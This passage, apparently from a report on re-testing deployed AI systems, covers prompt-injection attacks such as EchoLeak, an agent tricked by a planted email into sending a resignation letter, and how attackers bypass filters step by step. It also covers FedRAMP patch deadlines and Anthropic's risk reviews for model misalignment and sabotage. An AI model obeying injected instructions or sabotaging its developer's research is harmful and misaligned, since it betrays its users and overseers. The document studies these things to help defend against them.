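Programmers can often fix an ordinary software bug by correcting the faulty line of code and checking that the program now behaves properly. A language model's tendency to obey instructions in emails cannot be fixed this way, because it comes from training on a vast amount of text. Retraining the model to ignore one malicious message may leave it open to another, and may also make it worse at its job. For these reasons CSET told organisations to expect slow and imperfect fixes, which are often expensive or reduce performance, and to rely more on limiting the damage. CSET wrote before assistants like Copilot were common, but the April attempt to fix EchoLeak fits its description.

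Gruss told Goldman that the basic design flaw is that AI agents process trusted and untrusted text together. Separating them is difficult because the assistant has to act on some of what strangers write. A customer who emails "please cancel my order and refund me" is giving an instruction, and the retailer wants the assistant to help, so blocking every email that asks for something isn't an option.

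A filter that looks for malicious emails has the same difficulty. Suppose it stops 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of genuine emails. If the retailer receives 1,000 genuine emails a day, ten customers a day will get no answer. A stricter setting that stops 98% of attacks might block 5% of genuine emails, or 50 a day. The retailer has to decide how many genuine emails it will block to stop more attacks, and some attacks will get through at either setting.

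Adding safeguards helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If three filters each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1% of attacks pass all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But an attacker can work out how to pass the first filter, keep that part of the message and start on the second. Aim defeated Copilot's safeguards in roughly this way. The 0.1% figure might hold for random messages, but not for one that somebody has spent three months refining.

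Limits outside the model are more dependable. If the payment software rejects any refund above the price of the order, no wording in an email can change that, because the model doesn't control the rule. This rules out oversized refunds, though smaller thefts and leaked addresses are still possible. The retailer should therefore put the most important limits in ordinary software and use better filters and prompts to make the remaining attacks less frequent.

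### Testing variants as well as the reported attack

Once the engineers have a fix, they should send the reported email again, but a pass is weak evidence that the fix works. They knew the email when they wrote the fix, and may have blocked its wording without blocking the technique behind it. One of Copilot's filters had this weakness. According to Ravia, it detected one way of writing something it was meant to remove but missed others with the same effect.

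A stronger test uses variants of the attack. The retailer might put the instructions in three places (an email, an attachment and a product review), word them in five ways, including in other languages, and give them four aims, such as obtaining a refund or another customer's address. Combining these gives 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 variants.

Someone outside the engineering team should withhold some of them. Suppose she shows the engineers the 40 variants in emails and attachments but keeps back the 20 in product reviews. The results might be:

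| | Shown to the engineers | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | 40 | 20 |
| Successful before the fix | 24 | 12 |
| Successful after the fix | 0 | 6 |

Before the fix, 60% of the attack variants succeeded, both among those the engineers used for testing and among those withheld from them. After the fix, the engineers' own tests suggest that the problem is solved, but 30% of the withheld attacks still succeed. The engineers may have improved the prompt, which helped against both groups, and added a filter that checks only emails and attachments.

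Withholding a whole type of attack is better than withholding 20 at random. A random 20 would include attacks in emails and attachments that closely resemble those the engineers have seen, so the fix would appear to work better on new attacks than it does.

Once the engineers learn about the six failures and repair them, the 20 withheld variants no longer measure how the assistant handles an unfamiliar attack. They become regression tests, and the team needs to write a new withheld set for the next round. If the team instead keeps revising the fix until it passes the same 20, it is still fitting the fix to the test.

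The retailer should also send the repaired assistant a few hundred genuine emails, because an assistant that ignores every request would pass all 60 attack tests but be useless to customers.

After the fix, the retailer keeps the original email and all its variants as regression tests. It should store the attack texts where few people can reach them, and continue to run them only against invented data. The tests become less useful over time because the published attack may enter the training data of later models, which may then reject that email but still follow the instructions in an unfamiliar one.

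### When the attacker chooses the test

The 3/n bound on the failure rate after n clean trials doesn't protect the retailer from an attacker who adapts. Suppose variant v of an attack succeeds with probability s(v), and testers choose it with probability q(v). Their tests measure the average

Σ q(v) × s(v)

An attacker can look for the variant with the highest success rate, s(v), and use only that one. For example, suppose that one variant in 1,000 works every time and the others never work. If testers pick 60 variants at random, about 94% of the time they will see no successful attacks and correctly calculate that the average success rate is probably below 5%. The average is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the working variant will succeed every time.

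An attacker who sends 50 random variants a day will take 20 days on average to find that variant, and one who learns from each reply may need far fewer. More random tests would help the retailer, but it would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of hitting the variant at least once. It is usually better to study which attempts came close and change those, as an attacker would.

Software can do much of this work. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes one such system for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can act on pages for its user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train another language model to attack the agent. The attacking model proposes malicious text, a simulator shows it how the agent would respond, and it revises the text and tries again. OpenAI then uses the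 successful attacks to train a new version of the agent and to improve the safeguards around it.

OpenAI says this search found attack methods that neither its human testers nor outside reports had described, and that it updated the agent in response. In one example, a planted email caused the agent to send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI says the updated agent detected the attempt. The company reported these results itself and did not give attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the agent became. OpenAI also said it did not expect anyone to ever solve prompt injection completely.

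The method improves on a fixed set of variants because it adapts when the defence changes. OpenAI's attacker can also see the agent's reasoning, which outside attackers normally can't, so it may find weaknesses before they do. However, it can search only situations the simulator covers. It may also share blind spots with the agent if OpenAI built both from similar models, which is a good reason to keep human testers.

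A smaller company could run an automated search for successful injections every month, with a fixed budget, and record how many attempts the first one took. If the search took 200 attempts before a fix and finds nothing in 5,000 afterwards, the assistant has probably become harder to attack. The comparison works only if the search method stays the same, so the company should rerun the old method when it introduces a better one.

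### A proof about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has argued that no amount of repair can end this search. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) sets out a mathematical proof, which the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. According to NIST's announcement, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails (the rules, filters and other controls that block forbidden requests) is robust against every adversarial prompt.

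The proof treats guardrails as *checkers*, programs that take a statement and a proposed proof and return 1 if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. Vassilev first assumes that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. A policy then forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt.

He then adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. He fixes a number n and considers the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

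A program could go through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement. Most of this program stays the same whatever n is, and storing n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n. If it output a prompt, a program shorter than n would have produced that prompt, and the statement the checker confirmed would be false. The checker can therefore never confirm any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

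Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, called the context window. A second version of the theorem covers this case, assuming there are far fewer guardrails than possible prompts. Because a length limit makes the number of prompts finite, somebody could in principle list every dangerous one, but the list would be impossibly long. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of just 100 tokens.

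Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, which is a much stronger claim than the proof supports. The statements that a checker can't confirm are about the length of the programs that produce a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing that length. An assistant that refuses every request would be useless, but no prompt could evade its policy. The proof's search program must also be able to list the forbidden prompts, but recognising them is the main difficulty for a real guardrail. The conclusion needs another assumption, such as that the assistant must answer ordinary requests that it can't always tell from harmful ones.

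That assumption is plausible, and Vassilev gives practical reasons for it. People can express the same harmful request through metaphor, fiction or professional language, and an innocent question about how criminals break encryption may look like a request for instructions. These observations, and attacks such as EchoLeak, support continued testing better than the theorem does.

In June 2026, a year after the publication of EchoLeak, researchers at the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single click on a genuine Microsoft link could have exposed a user's emails, calendar and files, according to The Next Web. SearchLeak was a different attack, so it doesn't mean that the 2025 fix had failed. But a customer who kept rerunning the EchoLeak email would have had no warning of it.

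### A schedule without a final pass

If new attacks remain possible, an assistant will need further testing whatever earlier tests found. NIST reports that Vassilev advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails against those they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He aims to make finding an attack take more resources than attackers have. His proof doesn't show attackers how to construct an attack, so defenders can still make that harder.

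The retailer can estimate whether it has reached that point. Suppose finding a working attack costs $5,000 in effort, and staff notice the false refunds after about 20. If each refund averages $300, the attacker gains $6,000 and makes a profit. If the retailer caps automatic refunds at $50, the gain falls to $1,000 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Once somebody publishes a working attack, the cost of finding one falls to almost nothing, so the retailer should re-test even if it has only just completed a search.

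Neither the theorem nor the advice gives an interval between searches. The retailer could start with monthly searches, shorten the interval if they keep finding serious flaws, and treat the evidence as expired if nobody searches for three months. It should record the effort as well as the result, writing "two testers and 5,000 automated attempts found no way to obtain a refund" rather than "secure against prompt injection", so that a later reader can judge the claim.

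### Waiting for somebody to report the flaw

A re-testing trigger based on published attacks works only if a researcher finds the flaw and can report it, the supplier accepts the report, and somebody tells customers. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how easy suppliers make reporting flaws. They compiled a list of 264 AI vendors from nine product categories of the research firm Gartner, then looked for each vendor's public policy on reporting vulnerabilities.

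Of the vendors studied, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reports, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that develop models, about 8% had no channel, and 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities or included AI products. Among platforms for data science and machine learning, 68% had no channel.

A vendor with a reporting channel may still not want reports of prompt injection. Of the 14 policies that explicitly addressed it, ten accepted such reports and four excluded them. Only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaking, where users talk a model out of its own restrictions, accepted reports of it. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. This is reasonable for a chatbot that only talks to its user, but less so for an assistant that can spend a company's money.

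The study used a large sample, and two of the researchers independently classified 100 passages from the policies and agreed closely. However, it measures what vendors publish rather than how they respond. A vendor with no policy may still fix a flaw emailed to its engineers, and one whose policy never mentions AI may accept a report of prompt injection as an ordinary data leak. The researchers also found ten private programmes whose rules only invited testers could read. Their data run to August 2025, and more than 15 vendors had changed their AI rules that year, so the figures may understate current coverage.

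The sample also excludes companies, such as the retailer, that only put an AI chatbot on their website. The retailer should publish its own contact address, because a customer who notices a strange refund may be the first to discover an attack. Staff who read that inbox need to know that a message saying the assistant followed instructions in a product review is a security report.

These policies cover reports to a vendor but contain little about warnings to customers. Unless a law or contract sets a deadline, the vendor largely decides when to send those warnings. Researchers reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft, Microsoft accepted the report, and both published their findings, but customers did not learn of the flaw until five months after its discovery. The retailer therefore has to keep running its own searches on fixed dates, even when nobody has reported anything.

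## Legal deadlines that start when a vulnerability is found

US federal agencies now limit how long their cloud vendors can take to respond to a vulnerability. A company that sells them a cloud service normally needs certification from FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. FedRAMP's 2026 rules require the provider to assess every flaw it finds, and the assessment determines how many days it has to reduce the danger.

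The rules also apply to AI services. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had received FedRAMP Moderate authorisation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the old Low, Moderate and High levels are now Classes B, C and D, with a new transitional Class A below them. The newer of the two certification types, 20x, relies mainly on measured results, while the older, Rev5, relies mainly on documented plans.

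### How a provider rates a flaw

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires the provider to answer three questions about each flaw.

A vulnerability is likely to be exploitable if a likely attacker who knew about it could reach it and probably do harm. According to FedRAMP, most flaws that automated scanners find don't meet this test because exploiting them would take an unrealistic set of circumstances.

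A vulnerability counts as reachable from the internet if something sent from the internet could reach the faulty machine and trigger the flaw, even if the machine has no internet connection of its own. An email with hidden instructions would meet this test if an assistant on a closed network reads it.

*How badly could it affect agencies?* The provider chooses a rating from N0 to N5:

| Rating | Likely effect if somebody exploits the flaw |
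|---|---|
| N0 | Almost certainly none |
| N1 | Minimal, such as slower service for some users |
| N2 | Narrow, such as a leak of a very small amount of data |
| N3 | Disruptive for one agency, such as a leak of a large amount of data |
| N4 | Debilitating for one agency, or disruptive for several |
| N5 | Debilitating for several agencies |

"Debilitating" means that most users lose the service or that most of the agency's data is compromised. Under FedRAMP's (2026) definitions, a provider that doesn't know how bad the effect would be should assume it is debilitating. This is a sensible default because a provider that is slow to investigate gets a shorter deadline instead of a longer one.

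### The deadlines

The three answers lead to a number of days in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026):

| Class | Rating | Exploitable, reachable from the internet | Exploitable, not reachable from the internet | Not likely to be exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | N5 | 4 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| | N4 | 8 days | 32 days | 64 days |
| | N3 | 32 days | 64 days | 192 days |
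| | N2 | 96 days | 160 days | 192 days |
| C | N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| | N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| | N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| | N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |
| D | N5 | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| | N4 | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| | N3 | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| | N2 | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

The time limit starts when the provider finishes evaluating the flaw, not when it finds it. The evaluation should take at most seven days in Class B, five in Class C and two in Class D. A Class C provider could therefore take nine days to address an N4 flaw that attackers can reach from the internet, with five days for the evaluation and then the four listed in the table.

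To meet the deadline, the provider only has to lower the flaw's rating, not remove the flaw. FedRAMP distinguishes *remediation*, which eliminates a flaw, from *mitigation*, which makes it less dangerous but leaves it in place.

The periods are also recommendations. FedRAMP says providers "should" meet them but "must" evaluate and report flaws and say which are overdue. After 192 days, the provider must list any flaw it has not removed or fully mitigated as an *accepted vulnerability* and explain why. This list replaces the older plans of action, which FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says providers mostly used for accepting weaknesses for long periods. The new label describes this practice more accurately, but a provider can still leave a flaw open for a long time if it explains why.

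### One flaw from detection to repair

Suppose a company sells two agencies an AI assistant, certified at Class C, that summarises documents sent in by the public. A scan finds a flaw in the software that opens PDF files. An attacker could use a specially made PDF to take control of that software and copy other people's documents.

The flaw is reachable from the internet because the PDF software opens files from strangers, even though it has no internet connection of its own. Anyone who knew about the flaw could probably exploit it. An attacker could copy a large share of the documents at both agencies, though not most of them, so the provider rates the flaw N4 and now has a four-day deadline.

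The provider can't test a patch in that time, so on the second day it changes the PDF software's permissions. The software can now read only the file it is summarising, which lowers the rating to N2. The limit for an exploitable, reachable N2 flaw is 48 days, and the provider installs a tested patch well before then. Its report to the agencies might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tracking number | 2027-0143 |
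| Detection | Day 0, by automated scan |
| Evaluation completed | Day 3 |
| Reachable from the internet? | Yes |
| Likely to be exploitable? | Yes |
| Impact rating, past and current | N4, then N2 |
| Reductions so far | N2 on day 5 |
| Next reduction planned | N0 on day 23 |
| Overdue, or likely to be? | No |
| Other information that helps agencies | No customer action needed |
| Final outcome | Open; patch in testing |

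Providers must send agencies a readable report at least once a month, with enough detail to judge the risk but not so much that it helps an attacker. The required fields cover timing well but omit the affected software version and the test that showed the repair had worked, both of which a later tester would want. A provider can add these under other information.

The deadline depends heavily on the provider's own judgement. If the provider had decided that the flaw was unlikely to be exploitable, it would have had 64 days instead of four. FedRAMP warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgements will count against a provider's certification, but the agency may not discover them until somebody has exploited the flaw.

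The provider could also have blocked the malicious PDFs before they reached the software. FedRAMP does not count a flaw as reachable from the internet when such inputs are blocked first, so the limit would have been eight days. This rule makes sense for a malformed file that a filter can recognise reliably, but less sense for prompt injection, which filters block much less reliably.

### Checks on a calendar

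Deadlines that start when somebody finds a flaw are no use if nobody looks, so FedRAMP also sets intervals for checking. For the 20x type they are:

| What the provider checks | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sample of similar machines, for flaws | 7 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| Anything likely to drift, for flaws | 1 month | 14 days | 7 days |
| Everything else, for flaws | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |
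| Whether computer systems still work as documented | 7 days | 3 days | Not yet set |
| Whether people, policies and procedures do | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

The first three rows are recommendations and the last two are requirements. Rev5 providers have a month for the computer systems instead of a few days.

The three-monthly check covers what FedRAMP calls *non-machine-based* resources, such as a provider's policy that two named managers approve every new model. If one of them leaves and isn't replaced, somebody who compares the policy with recent approvals will notice the gap, which a scanner would not detect.

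*Persistent validation* means repeatedly checking, mostly with software, that security measures still work. Under 20x, the provider checks a list of security outcomes it is supposed to achieve, called Key Security Indicators. For example, it might check every three days that all administrators log in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. If one doesn't, FedRAMP counts the gap as a vulnerability. The provider has to rate it, and the table sets a deadline as it does for a software bug.

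The same is true if the check itself fails. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, written for the 20x pilot, required providers to treat both the problems a check found and any breakdown of the checking process as vulnerabilities. The 2026 rules keep this principle. It is one of their best features, because a monitor that has silently stopped working raises no alerts and so can't be told apart from one that has found no problems.

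FedRAMP also treats an out-of-date statement about a safeguard in a provider's record of its security decisions as a vulnerability. This is much like evidence expiry, except that the trigger is a mismatch with the real system instead of a date. FedRAMP bars providers from using generative AI to produce the factual record of a system's state, since that record should come from reading the system's settings, not from a model's guesses about them.

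An independent assessor still repeats its assessment, typically once a year. An earlier draft, FedRAMP's *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard*, proposed repeating it every nine months for Moderate services and covering only what had changed significantly since the last assessment.

### The directive behind the dates

FedRAMP had planned to make these rules compulsory on 1 June 2027. It moved the date because of Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which the cybersecurity agency CISA issued to federal agencies on 10 June 2026. The directive requires agencies to start meeting new repair deadlines by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026) concluded that its old process of monthly scans would not give agencies the assurance they needed by then.

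FedRAMP's vulnerability rules apply to both 20x and Rev5 services from 7 December 2026. Until 7 March 2027, a provider that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will notify all agencies of the plan. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any provider that still isn't ready.

CISA asks four yes-or-no questions about each flaw, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*:

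- Can people outside the agency reach the system?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used?
- Could an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would it give the attacker total control, or only partial control?

Agencies have between 3 and 60 days to fix the more urgent combinations and can leave the least urgent flaws until the next major upgrade. According to the security company Tenable, the strictest category gives agencies three days to fix flaws in the catalogue that give an attacker total control. The agency must also check whether an attacker has already got in, because a patch does not remove someone who got in before it was applied.

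The directive binds cloud companies directly only if their contracts require it. It reaches them through FedRAMP, which says that a provider following its rules will meet the directive's requirements. FedRAMP tells providers to remove any flaw in CISA's catalogue by CISA's date, even if they have already made it harmless.

### Why the deadlines are so short

Attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the old software with the new and seeing which lines changed. They can then write an attack on anyone who hasn't installed the update. The time this takes limits how long customers can safely wait to install it.

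In a 2024 analysis of time-to-exploit trends, the security company Mandiant put the average gap between a patch and the first known attack at 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023. An organisation that installed patches every 30 days would have patched before the average attack in 2018–19 but long after it in 2023. These averages cover only exploited flaws, which are a small minority, so they support short deadlines for dangerous flaws but not for all flaws.

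AI may shorten the gap further, since language models can help read changed code and write attacks. CISA (2026) gave this as a reason for the directive, but said only that AI "may further narrow" the time available, and its announcement included no measurements. The case for three days therefore rests partly on a forecast. The forecast is plausible, and waiting for firm data would mean acting only after attacks had occurred.

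### Less time to test the patch

One objection to short deadlines is that providers will install patches they have barely tested, and a bad patch can take down a service just as an attack can. The advisory firm IANS, in *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), calls the directive's deadlines unusually aggressive and shorter than those of most mature companies. It adds that they run in calendar days, so a three-day deadline that starts on a Friday evening leaves one working day.

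How long a provider should test a patch depends on the risk of leaving the flaw open during the test. Suppose there is a 2% chance each day that somebody exploits the flaw, at a cost of $1 million, so each day of delay costs $20,000 on average. An untested patch has a 10% chance of breaking the service, at a cost of $100,000, and a two-day test would catch 80% of bad patches. The test would save an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × $100,000 = $8,000 but add $40,000 in expected losses from exploitation, so the provider should install the patch immediately.

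Now suppose the provider can first switch off the feature that attackers would use, which cuts the daily chance of an attack to 0.1%. Two days of testing then add only $2,000 of risk and still save $8,000, so testing is worthwhile if two days without the feature cost less than the $6,000 difference.

This is the best reply to the objection, and FedRAMP's rules mostly allow it, because lowering the rating is enough to meet the deadline. Providers may also make major changes in an emergency without the usual advance notice, as long as they tell agencies and complete the assessment afterwards. The objection is stronger for flaws in CISA's catalogue, where a temporary measure doesn't replace the patch.

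Fixing a vulnerability can also require more retesting in an AI model than in ordinary software. A corrected PDF library should leave an assistant's summaries unchanged, so a short regression test may be enough, but a retrained model or rewritten system prompt can change any reply. The retailer needed six weeks to move its assistant to a new model, and no provider could do that properly in four days. With only four days, a provider would have to cut the assistant's permissions first and test the new model afterwards.

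### What "drift" means here

FedRAMP defines drift as changes to a system that cause it to deviate from its "intended and assessed state". Its examples include changes to configurations, installed software and privileges. Engineers usually call this *configuration drift*. If an administrator opens a network port for a test and forgets to close it, the system has drifted.

Input drift and concept drift can occur without any change to the system, so they differ from drift in FedRAMP's sense. Behaviour drift overlaps with FedRAMP's term only partly. A new model installed on the provider's servers could count, because it is a change to the software. But finding no configuration drift does not show that the system's answers are still right.

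### A patched system that gives worse answers

Suppose an agency uses a certified assistant to tell people whether they qualify for a benefit. The assistant's software is fully patched and passes every security check, but after an update its share of wrong answers rises from 4% to 12%. Do FedRAMP's rules require anyone to act?

The benefits assistant's wrong answers probably don't count as a vulnerability under FedRAMP's rules. FedRAMP takes its definition from US law, which describes a vulnerability as something that could help defeat the controls that protect a system against an "unauthorized effort" to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Nobody is attacking the assistant, and no control has failed. Even if wrong answers harm the integrity of information, the definition still requires a control to defeat. Providers must also check that systems are "operating as intended",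 but that check concerns FedRAMP's security practices, which don't include giving correct answers about benefits.

Some kinds of worse behaviour do count:

| Change in behaviour | A vulnerability? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant starts to obey instructions hidden in documents and sends files to outsiders | Yes | An attacker could use it to get round access controls |
| The provider's security record says that the assistant hides social security numbers, but it no longer does | Yes | A safeguard has failed and the record is out of date |
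| It wrongly turns away more applicants | Probably not | There is no attacker and no failed safeguard |
| The benefit rules change and it keeps giving the old answer | Probably not | The system is in its assessed state |

FedRAMP's rules on changes do little to fill this gap. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a provider that adds a model to an already approved AI service usually has until ten business days after finishing to tell agencies. An agency could therefore use the new model for two weeks before hearing of it. The provider must give 30 business days' notice before adding a new AI capability that handles agencies' data differently, for instance by training on it. Routine updates require no notice, and a provider might well classify a small update to an existing model as routine.

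The criteria FedRAMP (2025) published for choosing which AI services to process first cover matters such as login features, separation of customers' data and demand from at least five large agencies. None concerns the accuracy of the services' answers. This is reasonable for a security programme, but an agency would be wrong to treat a FedRAMP certification as evidence that a model still does its job.

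### The European duty to report attacks

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act starts its clock later, when a manufacturer learns that somebody is already exploiting a flaw. It covers "products with digital elements" sold in the EU, which means most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The manufacturer has to report in three stages, to the national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

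| When | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of learning of the attack | An early warning |
| Within 72 hours of learning of it | The product affected, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any measures taken or available to users |
| Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | A final report on the flaw, its severity and the fix |

The duty applies from 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market. Most of the Act's other duties, such as repairing flaws without delay, apply from 11 December 2027. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the attack and, where necessary, what they can do about it.

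The Act has no separate category for AI. It covers an AI model inside a phone app, a robot or a program that customers install, along with any remote service that the maker provides and the product needs to work. It generally does not cover chatbots that people use only through a website, or medical devices. Hospitals' sepsis alerts would therefore fall under the medical device rules and the AI Act's monitoring duties.

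A manufacturer whose AI program follows hidden instructions would have to report the flaw once it had reliable evidence that an attacker had used it. It would not have to report the flaw if a researcher found it first and nobody was known to have exploited it, as with EchoLeak. FedRAMP's deadlines would start in both cases. A decline in the quality of the program's answers would not require a report or start FedRAMP's deadlines.

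### What an agency can put in a contract

The same gap exists in military purchasing. A 2026 study of the US defence software acquisition pathway, a route for buying software that changes often, found no clear triggers for dealing with drift or reauthorising a system.

Agencies can close much of the gap themselves. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-22, which gives civilian agencies guidance on buying AI. Its contract terms let agencies test and monitor a system throughout the contract, and require the vendor to notify them before adding new AI features or components. Advance notice is better than FedRAMP's notice after the fact, but a vendor might argue that a model retrained under the old name is not a new component, so the contract should state that it counts as one.

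The benefits agency could go further and apply FedRAMP's method to the quality of answers. For example, it could keep 1,000 questions with known answers that the vendor never sees, and test the system on them every month and after every notice of a change. If more than 6% of the answers were wrong, the vendor would have five days to explain the drop in accuracy and ten to restore the previous model. If more than 10% were wrong, staff would take over the decisions the same day. The agency would have to update the known answers itself whenever the benefit rules changed, because the vendor couldn't see the questions.

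## Frontier AI companies: fixed intervals and off-cycle reviews

The companies that develop the most capable AI models largely write their own rules for retesting them. They also look for more extreme risks than wrong answers about benefits, such as a model sabotaging its developer's research or helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed rules and has revised them eight times since September 2023.

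### From computing power to the calendar

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy also required Anthropic to test its models every three months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy updates page that it finished one round of tests three days late. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

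Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last of the version 2 policies, kept the new rule. Anthropic had to make a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in *effective compute*, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a company uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for instance with better prompts or tools.

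If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the time until it has grown by a factor m is

t = 12 × ln m / ln g months

Anthropic uses ninefold growth a year to illustrate a normal pace and 81-fold growth to illustrate progress at double that pace. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also had compute triggers in their first frameworks. With Anthropic's growth figures, the three triggers would have come due this often:

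| Company | Trigger | Normal pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | Twofold rise | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Anthropic (2024) | Fourfold rise | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | Sixfold rise | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

A compute trigger therefore leads to a review sooner when progress speeds up, unlike a fixed date. But it mostly applies to new models, because a released model's effective compute stays the same even if users discover how to get more out of it. Anthropic's six-month rule on elicitation partly covered this gap.

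### What version 3.4 requires

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced the compute trigger with regular Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models and the riskier of its internal-only models, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. No later version seems to have appeared by early December, though UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* says the company is considering an update.

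Two events require an analysis between reports:

- Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed.
- Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either by automating research or through *misalignment*, which means acting on aims its developers didn't intend. It then has 30 days to publish.

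The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, not when its staff begin to use the model, and Anthropic has set itself no deadline for reaching it. FedRAMP's deadlines for cloud providers also start after an evaluation, but FedRAMP says the evaluation should take no more than seven days.

Even when Anthropic meets every deadline, the published evidence can be fairly old. The August 2026 report describes the company as of 15 July and came out on 14 August. If the next report comes out six months later, the July information will be seven months old by then.

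### Reassessing risk without repeating a test

The policy requires Anthropic to reassess risk but not to re-run particular tests. For each model in a Risk Report, the company must present evaluations and other evidence and explain its conclusions. It may analyse similar models together and use results it already has.

When a company reassesses risk, it asks whether its overall conclusion still holds, given who can use the model, which safeguards are working and what attackers have learned. Re-running a test only measures the model again. Suppose a model failed 48 of 50 difficult biology tasks in January. If nobody changes it, it will probably fail about 48 again in July, but researchers may have shown in the meantime that it succeeds at most of them with a better search tool. The risk would then be higher, and repeating the January test would not reveal the increase.

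Re-running tests is still the best way to find behaviour drift, which staff could miss if they only reread the old evidence. A good review therefore needs some new measurements, and under version 3.4 Anthropic decides which ones.

### What Anthropic tested again

The Risk Reports of February and August 2026 combine new tests with older evidence. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show differences between them, so repeating the tests would have revealed little.

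Anthropic reported results from CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company has already solved. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic has no plans to release. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

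Testing older models on a new benchmark gives Anthropic a baseline for Model 2. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, which probably lowered that model's score more than the others'.

For weaker models, Anthropic relied more on inference. In February it argued that the risk of automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable" model, so it applied its conclusion about its strongest model to the rest. In August it focused its misalignment analysis on Mythos 5 and Model 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes about one of its 186 pages to the other models, according to its contents page.

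This reasoning works well for abilities. If a stronger model can't design a dangerous virus, a weaker one almost certainly can't either. It works less well for behaviour and safeguards, because a weaker model may be easier to manipulate. In the 2023 comparison of two GPT-4 versions, a popular trick for bypassing refusals worked more than twice as often on the older version as on the newer one.

Anthropic also reviews a model before using it widely inside the company. According to thezvi, the evidence for this review comes mostly or entirely from checkpoints, copies of the model saved earlier in training. The final model may behave differently, so Anthropic first used Model 2 only in places with better controls. This precaution is reasonable, but the controls have to work before anyone has fully tested the model.

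In April, between the two reports, Anthropic published a separate analysis of Mythos Preview, which rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. Anthropic also acknowledged making errors that showed less rigour than it would need for more capable models.

### Eleven months without the filters

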